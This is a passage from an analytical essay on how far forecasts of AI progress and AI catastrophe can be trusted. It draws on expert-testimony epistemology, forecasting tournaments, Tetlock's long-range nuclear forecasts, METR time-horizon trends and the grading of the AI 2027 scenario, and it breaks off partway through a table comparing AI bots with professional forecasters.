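People who forecast AI probably rarely copy each other blindly, but they often share sources. Many forecasts of fast progress, for example, draw on the same METR series. The philosopher John Pollock had suggested treating experts as independent unless there was evidence otherwise, and Goldman replied that people in one field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third party. A smaller group can therefore deserve more weight than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.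 Sceptics about AI may also share sources, so a novice can't simply discount one camp.

Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement. An institution certifies a trainee when she has mastered the methods and accepts the facts that the institution regards as fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that examiners were satisfied with someone's work on learning systems, but they could not have tested whether she can forecast the 2040s. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession to warn that a field can have abundant credentials and doubtful expertise. Superforecasters earned their title by accuracy, though on other questions.

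Experts can appraise each other in a way that novices can't, by comparing a colleague's opinions with their own. This works well when the appraiser's opinions have passed some test. But a researcher who is sure that AGI will come by 2030, and who rates colleagues on AGI timelines by whether they agree, is relying on an untested opinion, much as Roxanne relied on untested readings to check her gauge.

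Evidence of experts' interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, a company that is raising money gains if investors expect AGI soon. An organisation that campaigns about catastrophic risk may raise money more easily if the public thinks the danger is close, and a company that sells human forecasts has a reason to doubt machine ones. Goldman thinks a novice can rely on this kind of evidence when one expert is clearly biased and the other isn't. It is much less useful when experts on several sides have interests, and the people with the best inside evidence about AI often work for the organisations with the most at stake.

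He worried more about biases that a whole field shares, for instance when researchers habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is in order to win funding. A novice would have trouble detecting this, because the other experts she might ask would share the bias. Evidence about interests can only lower her trust, since a retired professor with nothing to gain from any date may still have no idea when AGI will arrive.

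### The eclipse, and experts' pupils

Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers without sharing her knowledge, because a statement is esoteric, or beyond novices' ability to judge, only relative to a position, and positions change with time. In his example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only have guessed whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly makes such statements in advance and they keep turning out true, novices can infer that she has some special information or method, without learning what it is.

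Likewise, a layperson who can't fix an air conditioner can see that it runs again after a technician has worked on it. Goldman adds that many of these questions have a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will relieve an illness, so a correct answer is unlikely to be a guess. A correct forecast of the year AGI arrives could more easily be a guess, since only a few dozen years are plausible.

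Some AI forecasts are like predictions of eclipses, in that anyone can later check whether they came true. In 2022 hardly anyone could have said with confidence whether AI would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but now anyone can look it up. The arrival of AGI may be harder to check, since people might disagree about whether it had happened.

A more important difference is that the astronomers had a record of predicting the same kind of event. In 2000, people already had good reason to believe their prediction of an eclipse in 2130, because the same method had correctly predicted many earlier eclipses. AGI has never arrived before, so a forecaster of AGI has to rely on a record from other questions. How many outcomes even that record needs is a further problem.

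Goldman also extends trust from proven experts to the people they train. If some astronomers have shown their expertise, their pupils probably have similar information and methods, although some teachers pass on their skills better than others. Novices can also ask proven experts about other people, whether or not the experts trained them. A few good track records can therefore support trust in a large profession, but the chain has to start with somebody whose own forecasts came true. Superforecasters can teach others how to forecast next year's events, and their pupils may well become good at it. That gives a novice a reason to trust the pupils' forecasts for next year, but not for the 2040s, because the teachers' own forecasts for that decade are also untested.

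### The argument that nobody can now be shown to be an expert

Let "long-run AI outcomes" mean events such as the arrival of AGI or an AI catastrophe, decades away or at an unknown date. To show that someone is an expert is to put other people in a position to believe it with justification. The case against AI forecasters then runs as follows:

1. A person is an expert on long-run AI outcomes only if she would forecast them reliably.
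2. Other people are justified in believing that she would only if they have evidence of it that they could point to. *(An externalist rejects this premise.)*
3. That evidence must be either a track record on long-run AI outcomes or some indirect sign, such as arguments, agreement, credentials, a lack of bias or a record on other questions, which there is reason to think goes with reliability on long-run AI outcomes.
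4. Nobody has a track record on long-run AI outcomes that is good enough, because the events haven't happened and most of the deadlines haven't passed.
5. Without such track records, nobody has reason to think that any indirect sign goes with reliability on these outcomes.
6. Therefore nobody can now be shown to be an expert on long-run AI outcomes.

Externalists object to premise 2 with the case of Helen. If her way of picking forecasters is reliable, she can be justified in believing that her blogger is an expert, even though she can point only to the blogger's resemblance to a teacher. This objection blocks the conclusion as worded but achieves little else, because Helen has no evidence to give a doubter. If "showing" means satisfying a reasonable doubter, the argument doesn't need premise 2. Externalism is more useful against a stronger conclusion that people sometimes draw, that no experts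 on long-run AI outcomes exist. The argument's six steps don't support that conclusion, and Ruth would be a counterexample to the inference.

An internalist who wants to resist the argument should question premise 5 instead. That premise would be false if success on some other set of questions supported forecasts of long-run AI outcomes roughly as well as success in predicting past eclipses supports a prediction of the next one. It is also too strong if it demands proof, since an indirect sign of reliability may be weak evidence even if nobody has tested it on outcomes in the 2040s. For example, the domain experts' better forecasts of the four AI outcomes are weak evidence about their view of AI in 2030 and weaker evidence about their view of 2050.

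The argument also doesn't rule out showing now that a forecaster is unreliable about the 2040s, even if showing that she is reliable has to wait. Anyone who was confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2000 was wrong. A forecaster whose probabilities that an event will and won't happen by the same date add up to more than 100% has made an error we can identify before the outcome is known.

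## Forecasts whose outcomes come late or never

The argument against long-run AI forecasters relied on the premise that nobody has a good enough track record on long-run AI outcomes. Some forecasters will eventually have one. But some forecasts about AI will never be scored, and the rest may be too few to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

### How a forecast escapes its score

There are at least five ways this can happen, and rewording the question helps with only some of them.

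| Why nobody can score it | Example | Would a different question help? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is decades away | AGI will arrive by 2060 | Only if it is about something nearer |
| People dispute the terms | AI will be as intelligent as a person by 2035 | Yes, if someone settles the terms in advance |
| Its condition was never met | If governments cap the size of training runs, AGI will not arrive before 2045 | No |
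| It changed the outcome | AI will cause a disaster by 2035, a warning that leads governments to prevent one | Asking what happens if nobody acts only makes it conditional |
| Nobody would be left | AI will have killed everyone by 2100 | Partly, by asking about disasters with survivors |

The records needed to check a long-range forecast may not exist when its date arrives. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts of ten years or more for Open Philanthropy and found it difficult to learn much from them. One from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. When researchers he had commissioned tried to check this precise forecast, their two sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range forecasting studies had gone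 back to check the forecasts.

Some old forecasts about AI are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by 2000, so the forecast was either right or badly wrong, depending on the answer. One remedy is to name a judge who will decide whether the forecast came true. Muehlhauser thinks this could make almost any vague forecast precise but is often far too expensive. It also changes the question, because the forecaster now has to predict the judge's opinion as well as the state of AI.

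Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer more conditional questions. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. But governments can't both adopt a policy and refrain from it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance if governments leave training runs alone and a 30% chance if they cap them. Only one of these forecasts can ever be scored, so scoring can't test the difference between them, which is what the official wanted to know.

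Sarma and colleagues also list reflexivity, the tendency of forecasts to shape what they predict, among the obstacles to validating forecasts of AGI. If a forecaster publishes a 30% chance of an AI disaster by 2035, governments tighten their rules in response, and no disaster happens, her Brier score is 0.09, while a rival who said 1% scores 0.0001. These scores would be the same whether the rival understood AI better or the forecaster's warning prevented the disaster. Conversely, if investors believe a forecast of rapid progress and pay for more computing power, the forecast may come true partly because someone made it.

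Forecasts of extinction have an additional problem because only people who denied it would happen can ever be proved right. Normally, a forecaster expects her best Brier score from stating the probability she believes. But if scores exist only in futures where people survive, a forecast of p always scores p², so she does best by saying 0% whatever she believes. The most dismissive forecaster would therefore always have the best record, even if the danger had been very high. Forecasts of lesser catastrophes don't have this problem, since there would be people left to score them.

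### The arithmetic of rare events

Even when rare events can be scored, it takes many of them to tell forecasters apart. Say Priya gives each of a series of unlikely events a 10% chance, and Owen gives each of them 1%. A layperson who starts at even odds between them wants to reach 20 to 1 in favour of whoever is right. If the events are independent and comparable, she can work out how many she needs:

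1. When an event happens, the odds move towards Priya by a factor of 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10, because she thought it ten times as likely as Owen did.
2. When an event doesn't happen, the odds move towards Owen by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1.
3. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions. An event is worth ln 10, or 2.303, to Priya, and a non-event is worth ln 1.1, or 0.095, to Owen. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0.
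4. If the true rate is 10%, Priya gains on average 0.1 × 2.303 − 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.144 per question. She needs about 3.0 ÷ 0.144, or 21 questions.
5. If the true rate is 1%, Owen gains on average 0.99 × 0.095 − 0.01 × 2.303 = 0.071 per question. He needs about 3.0 ÷ 0.071, or 42 questions.

These are averages, and the number of rare events can differ a lot from the average. The next table shows what could happen over 21 questions if Priya is right that the true rate is 10%.

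| Events that happen | Chance of this | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 7 to 1 for Owen |
| One | 26% | 1.5 to 1 for Priya |
| Two | 28% | 16 to 1 for Priya |
| Three or more | 35% | At least 180 to 1 for Priya |

After 21 questions, the layperson has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right forecaster, and a one-in-nine chance of clearly preferring the wrong one. With 42 questions, the chance of success rises to about 80%.

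Large numbers of ordinary questions can also fail to separate forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models contestants whose forecasts miss the true probabilities by random amounts, which are typically larger for some contestants than for others. Even 100 questions are too few for the results to properly reflect these differences in long-term accuracy. Winning such a tournament is weaker evidence of being one of the best forecasters than winning a sports tournament is of being one of the best teams.

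### How many such events AI offers

No AI catastrophe on the scale that people worry about has happened, and forecasts of one before 2100 can be checked against only this century. Separate questions about 2030, 2050 and 2100 don't provide three independent events, because a catastrophe before 2030 would resolve all of them.

Counting each year without a catastrophe as a separate event gives no more evidence in total than counting the whole century as one event. Suppose Priya gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance and Owen gives it 1%. Every year without one is evidence for Owen, but a full century of them multiplies the odds in his favor by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, however each forecaster spreads the risk over the century. The odds would move from even to only 1.1 to 1, so someone who was 50% confident in Owen at the start should be 52% confident in him at the end.

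Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against more events than forecasts of catastrophe can, but those events are rarely independent. If the four AI achievements from the 2022 tournament had been independent, multiplying the probabilities each group gave them would favour domain experts over superforecasters by about 65 to 1. However, three of the four were benchmark scores by language models, which probably rose together as the models improved. If all four had the same cause, they would count as roughly one event, and the odds in favour of domain experts from any one of them are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

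A forecaster could use comparable events outside AI, such as accidents with other new technologies. There are enough of those to reach 21 or 42. But the calculation only works if all the events have roughly the same probability, and deciding whether an AI catastrophe belongs with nuclear accidents, industrial accidents or neither raises the reference-class problem again.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

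Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found no study free of serious flaws that scored a large and varied set of long-range forecasts. Old forecasts often lacked probabilities, and he rarely had a simple baseline to compare them with. Philip Tetlock's work came closest, though most questions in the project that identified the superforecasters looked only one to six months ahead. His earlier research on political experts included some 25-year forecasts, and the last of those about nuclear proliferation and national borders came due in 2022.

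In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power after at least one test explosion. Those in 1997 also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally, which gave 15 nuclear specialists across the two years and 9 border specialists. The table shows average Brier scores.

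| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Rule: the overall frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Rule: nothing changes | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

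Nuclear specialists were clearly better than other forecasters at 10 and 25 years, and both groups beat the simple baselines. This is an achievement, since nobody could have known the overall frequencies in advance. At 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the changes in nuclear status that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. On borders, however, specialists were no better than the others, and both groups' errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

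The nuclear result rests on few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the specialists' advantage comes largely from having been more confident about those three countries. The statistical tests used 126 average scores, one for each country at each horizon, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters "a sporting chance", and accept that a sceptic can object to the selection. To check whether the specialists had only been lucky, they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power, and separately looked at only the hardest cases. The specialists kept their lead in both checks.

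The study shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but whether it is encouraging about AI depends on whether AI is more like nuclear proliferation or border changes. Like nuclear proliferation, advanced AI requires large programmes run by a limited number of organisations. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists may have done better because the science of building a bomb is much better defined than the politics of changing a border. In 1997 everyone knew that a nuclear weapon was possible, and the question was which governments would choose to build one and succeed. Nobody has built AGI, and forecasters disagree about what it would take. This is a reason to expect the specialists' lead on nuclear weapons to carry over poorly to AI.

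Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated the error trends to 50 and 100 years. On their curves, nuclear specialists forecasting a century ahead would still easily beat answering 50% to every question, while the border forecasters would do no better than that after about 50 years. Three horizons are a weak basis for extrapolating that far. Answering 50% is also easy to beat when only 12% of the listed countries change status. It always scores 0.25, while predicting no change scored 0.12 at 25 years.

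### Twenty-five years without a nuclear war

The forecasters of 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which resembles an AI catastrophe more than a change of borders does. Nuclear specialists gave it 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25. Other forecasters gave it 13% and 18%. No one did so in either period, so the specialists scored better.

The specialists' better record doesn't help to choose between the two groups' forecasts for 2047 and 2097, because those forecasts are nearly the same. Specialists gave 29% for 2047 and 40% for 2097, and the other forecasters gave 30% and 42%. This agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are right.

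A single event could also have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. They point out that, as a matter of logic, the best forecasters will lose their lead whenever a danger strikes that they dismissed more than everyone else did. They recommend the logarithmic score for such questions.

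We also can't find out whether the specialists were right to be less worried. Tetlock and colleagues note that the true risk in those years may have been 5% a year, and the world was lucky, or it may have been a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a war is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. The peace was therefore only about 3.6 times as likely under a negligible risk as under a 5% one. History happened once, so we can't count how often a war would have broken out under the same conditions.

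### Short-run accuracy and the risk by 2100

A track record would be most useful if it could settle long-run disagreements. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. If the people whose forecasts for 2024 were accurate had mostly been on one side, that would have been some reason to lean towards it.

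The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on resolved short-term questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the institute split participants into four groups by accuracy, it found no consistent link between accuracy and any particular position on long-term risk. It concluded that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

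This means that people who think the danger from AI is small can't claim the support of the most accurate forecasters, who were not unusually optimistic in the tournament. Nor can people who fear AI appeal to the short-run accuracy of the pessimists. It also weakens one reason for relying on the tournament's estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis that appeared before the accuracy results, treats the tournament's estimates of future biological catastrophes as the "gold standard" because the participants included people with a track record, access to relevant expertise and incentives to do well. But the track record was on short-term questions, and the accuracy prizes were for questions about 2024 and 2030, so the organisers could not directly reward accuracy about 2100. Even if the estimates are the best available, they may not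 be good.

The finding leaves open whether short-run accuracy helps in predicting 2100. The institute correlated accuracy with the size of people's risk estimates, because nobody can yet measure how good the estimates are. Suppose the right figure for some risk is 5%. Three forecasters with good short-run records say 4%, 5% and 6%, and three with poor records say 1%, 5% and 25%. The median is 5% in both groups, although the first group is much closer to the truth on average. If forecasters' errors are as likely to be too high as too low, better forecasters will be closer to the right answer without giving consistently higher or lower estimates. Comparing the groups' medians can't reveal this, but comparing the spread within each group might give some evidence of it.

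A weak link could also have gone undetected because a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If the true correlation between skill and worry were 0.3, and only a fifth of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences in skill, the expected correlation between scores and worry would be 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The one-fifth share is an assumption, but short tournaments and small differences between participants make a low share plausible.

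The 38 questions also covered several subjects, and skill in forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judgement of AI. Correlating estimates of AI risk with accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but it would use only a handful of closely related questions.

### What 2030 could add

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One of the AI questions is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the odds will shift towards domain experts by a factor of 9. If he hasn't, they will shift towards superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). Both groups think the second outcome is much likelier, so by either forecast the question will probably provide little evidence about which group is more reliable.

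The other AI questions include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research and development, labour force participation in OECD countries, and the share of American GDP from software and information services. These questions are valuable because they concern the economic effects of AI, which the resolved questions mostly didn't cover. Domain experts were closer to the truth on benchmarks, but they may turn out to have overestimated AI's economic effects. If so, their better record on benchmarks would be a poor guide to the accuracy of their views about the consequences of AI.

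Some of the questions will hardly separate the groups. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the outcome will count about equally for or against both. Most participants also gave very low probabilities to existential catastrophes by 2030. If one group said 1% and the other 0.1%, a decade without a catastrophe would favour the second group by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.01 to 1.

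The most useful result may be whether forecasters who were accurate in the short run are also accurate five to eight years ahead. The institute plans to examine this, and whether those who do well at that range have different views about long-term risk. In the nuclear forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored, the group that led after 5 years still led after 25, which suggests that accuracy can last in a suitable domain. If it also lasts from 2025 to 2030 on questions about AI, that would be some reason to give the more accurate participants extra weight on somewhat longer horizons. It would be a much weaker reason to do so for 2100, which was almost ten times as far away as 2030 when the participants made their forecasts. If the best forecasters of 2025 do no better than the rest in 2030, there will be little reason to expect them to do better for 2100.

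## Methods tested on other questions

Nobody has a record on automated AI research, but Nora could still say that she used a method with a good record on other questions. People often defend AI forecasts in this way. The argument has three steps:

1. Method M has given reliable forecasts on questions that have resolved.
2. The AI question is like those questions in every respect that affects M's reliability.
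3. So M's answer to the AI question deserves trust.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, the similarity premise, because anyone can check step 1 by looking up scores. The questions need to be alike only in ways that affect how well the method works. A thermometer that works in water also works in milk, because the difference between the two liquids doesn't affect how mercury expands. Questions about AI can differ from the tested ones in subject, time horizon, and whether anything similar has happened before. Each difference may matter for one method and not for another.

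### Superforecasters' habits

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, adjust slightly for what is unusual about the current case, and revise as news arrives. Other people can learn these habits. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the superforecasters, gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training, which improved their Brier scores by 6% to 11% on the project's short-term questions.

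Astral Codex Ten calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to break down. One of its examples is that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Someone could arrive at 5% by starting from a standard rule for events that have never happened, which puts the chance in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. The prizes date from 2000, so the rule gives about 4%, and a small upward adjustment for recent progress gives 5%. But the rule treats 2026 as much like 2005, when no AI system could have attempted such a problem.

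Some specialists who spoke to the blog doubt that the method is flawed. Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and AI achievements tend to arrive together, so several misses may come from a single piece of bad luck. That would be a good defence if the misses all came from one unexpected year. It gets weaker each year that the same people miss in the same direction, because bad luck is less likely than a flawed method to keep producing the same error.

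People who follow AI closely don't always make this mistake. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 predicted that the best system would reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs to fix, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overshooting shouldn't lead forecasters as a whole to change their views much.

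To use superforecasters' habits to predict when AGI will arrive, we have to assume that some class of past events gives a sensible starting estimate and that small adjustments to it are enough. If AGI is coming soon, the second assumption is probably false, because the estimate would need a very large adjustment.

### Combining many forecasts

Aggregation requires little skill from its user, who takes the median of many forecasts or reads the price in a prediction market. It works very well on questions that resolve soon. The median was much more accurate than the typical participant in the 2022 tournament. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, and Dominus checked whether anyone could improve on it. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price, and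 none beat it by more than we would expect from luck across so many comparisons.

How much crowd forecasts improve on simple methods depends on the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for sports results, and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. The post argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while sports markets beat it by 0.04.

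Adding more forecasters can also make an aggregate worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a Metaculus contest between professional forecasters and AI bots. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

Metaculus can identify good bots because it has scores for their forecasts. Nobody has scores for forecasts of AGI's arrival, so anyone combining those forecasts has to include every forecaster or choose among them in some other way. They also have to assume that enough of the forecasters know something relevant and that the forecasters' errors aren't all in the same direction.

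### METR's trend

Many of the earliest predicted dates for AGI come from extrapolating trends. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizons of successive leading systems lie close to a straight line, which forecasters can extend to predict the horizons of later systems.

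The direction of the trend has been much steadier than its speed. According to Sarma and colleagues, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had been assuming 5.5 months. In April 2026 Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, because METR's revised set of tasks showed faster growth, new systems had kept up the pace since 2024, and they had reanalysed the older data. Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four, so a forecaster who correctly predicted that the trend would continue could still have been wrong about the horizon by a factor of about six.

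Forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon is long enough. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The table shows how long it would take to reach each target from a horizon of 1.5 hours, the starting point given to the LEAP panel in spring 2026. It assumes a constant doubling time and 2,000 working hours a year.

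| Doubling time | Time to reach one year of work | Time to reach three years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.1 years | 7.0 years |
| 5.5 months | 4.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 4 months | 3.5 years | 4.0 years |

The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the target. Changing the doubling time from seven months to four brings the date forward by up to three years, while tripling the target delays it by less than one. Kokotajlo's own median was mid-2028, earlier than any date in the table, partly because progress in his model can speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

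All of this relies on a trend measured on tasks of up to several hours. One year of work is more than a thousand times longer than the table's starting point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes "huge weaknesses" in using the trend to predict when the automated coder will arrive. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether the doublings will get faster.

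Evidence from inside AI companies tests the similarity premise directly, since it shows whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real work. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons implied by benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the benchmark horizons three or four times as long as those at the companies.

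A constant gap wouldn't matter much. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is growing. If so, real work is following its own slower trend, and the date depends on that trend.

Two people who agree about benchmarks may still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI observes that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but says the two views didn't have to go together. Someone may expect AGI late because she thinks benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to the abilities that matter. If the forecasts of higher scores proved correct, that would count against the first reason but hardly at all against the second.

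The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It estimates how quickly uplift minus one is doubling. If engineers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift minus one is 0.5. After one doubling it is 1, and they are twice as fast. Uplift is closer to what people care about, but it is hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by METR in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. An extrapolation from what engineers report could therefore start from a positive value of uplift minus one when the true value is negative.

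### Grading AI 2027

Unlike trend lines, causal models include an account of why AI improves, linking progress to computing power, researchers' work and AI's own contribution. A scenario presents one possible course of events as a story with dates. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. *AI 2027* also includes predictions about 2025, so that the early part of the story could be checked before the ending was due.

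AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains how they use these checks. They write a detailed trajectory, wait, measure how fast events are moving compared with it, and shift the rest of the forecast to match. These are some of the results:

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
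| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | A trajectory that leads to superhuman coding in March 2027 | 1.04 times the scenario's pace, or 0.66 times the pace on the published graph |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The project averaged over categories and concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the writers didn't think deserved so much weight. At 65%, the events of 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The writers also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

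The horizon has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The better grade comes from comparing events with a corrected trajectory, which is a fairer test of the model. The worse one comes from using the graph that readers saw, which is a fairer test of what the public was told.

The project also found that AI was speeding up research by less than the scenario had predicted. In a reply to the blog Second Thoughts, a project member explained that this grade was so low mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, when the scenario began. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's estimates for Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Within one year, the project had graded the scenario's speed-up, which drives the whole story, as too fast and then too slow.

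The evidence for the newer grade is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence of better quality. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

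A good grade on the 2025 predictions would also be weak evidence for the scenario's ending. *AI 2027* differs from slower forecasts in its feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The loop adds very little in the first year, so a forecaster who rejected it could have predicted nearly the same revenue and benchmark scores. The early checks therefore mostly test assumptions that both forecasters share. They could still have caught serious mistakes, and a pace of 10% would have been strong evidence against the scenario.

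The method has one longer test. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, described in a blog post how AI would develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that he got most of it right. Among his errors, he expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. This is an impressive record for a five-year forecast. But the writer who praised it is a co-author of *AI 2027*, and people remember the post because its predictions did well. Without knowing how many similar scenarios others wrote in 2021, we can't tell how much of its success is due to the method.

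Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out the details is valuable even if a particular hypothesis is unlikely. If a scenario makes ten independent claims that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are true is 11%. Anyone who wants a date from a scenario has to treat the story as one sample from a model and assume that the model's feedback loop has roughly the right strength.

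### AI systems as forecasters

Companies now build forecasting systems from language models. Cassi AI's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters what it finds, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

ForecastBench tests AI forecasters only on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In its first round, in 2024, Karger and colleagues found that the best language models did about as well as the median member of the public and clearly worse than superforecasters. Superforecasters still led in October 2025, when Bastani and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, and Cassi's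 system ranked above them on market questions.

Calling a system "indistinguishable" from superforecasters is a weaker claim than calling it equal to them. When the institute tested whether Cassi's system was as accurate as superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap as large as the observed one would be common even between equally accurate forecasters. But the test would often miss a real difference. The superforecasters' forecasts also date from 2024, which Good Judgment has criticized. One superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment raised the problem that developers enter many systems, so one will eventually pass the human benchmark by chance.

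Metaculus gives professionals and bots the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem of an old human baseline. The table shows Wilson's figures for the bot team's score per question against the professionals, where 0 means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
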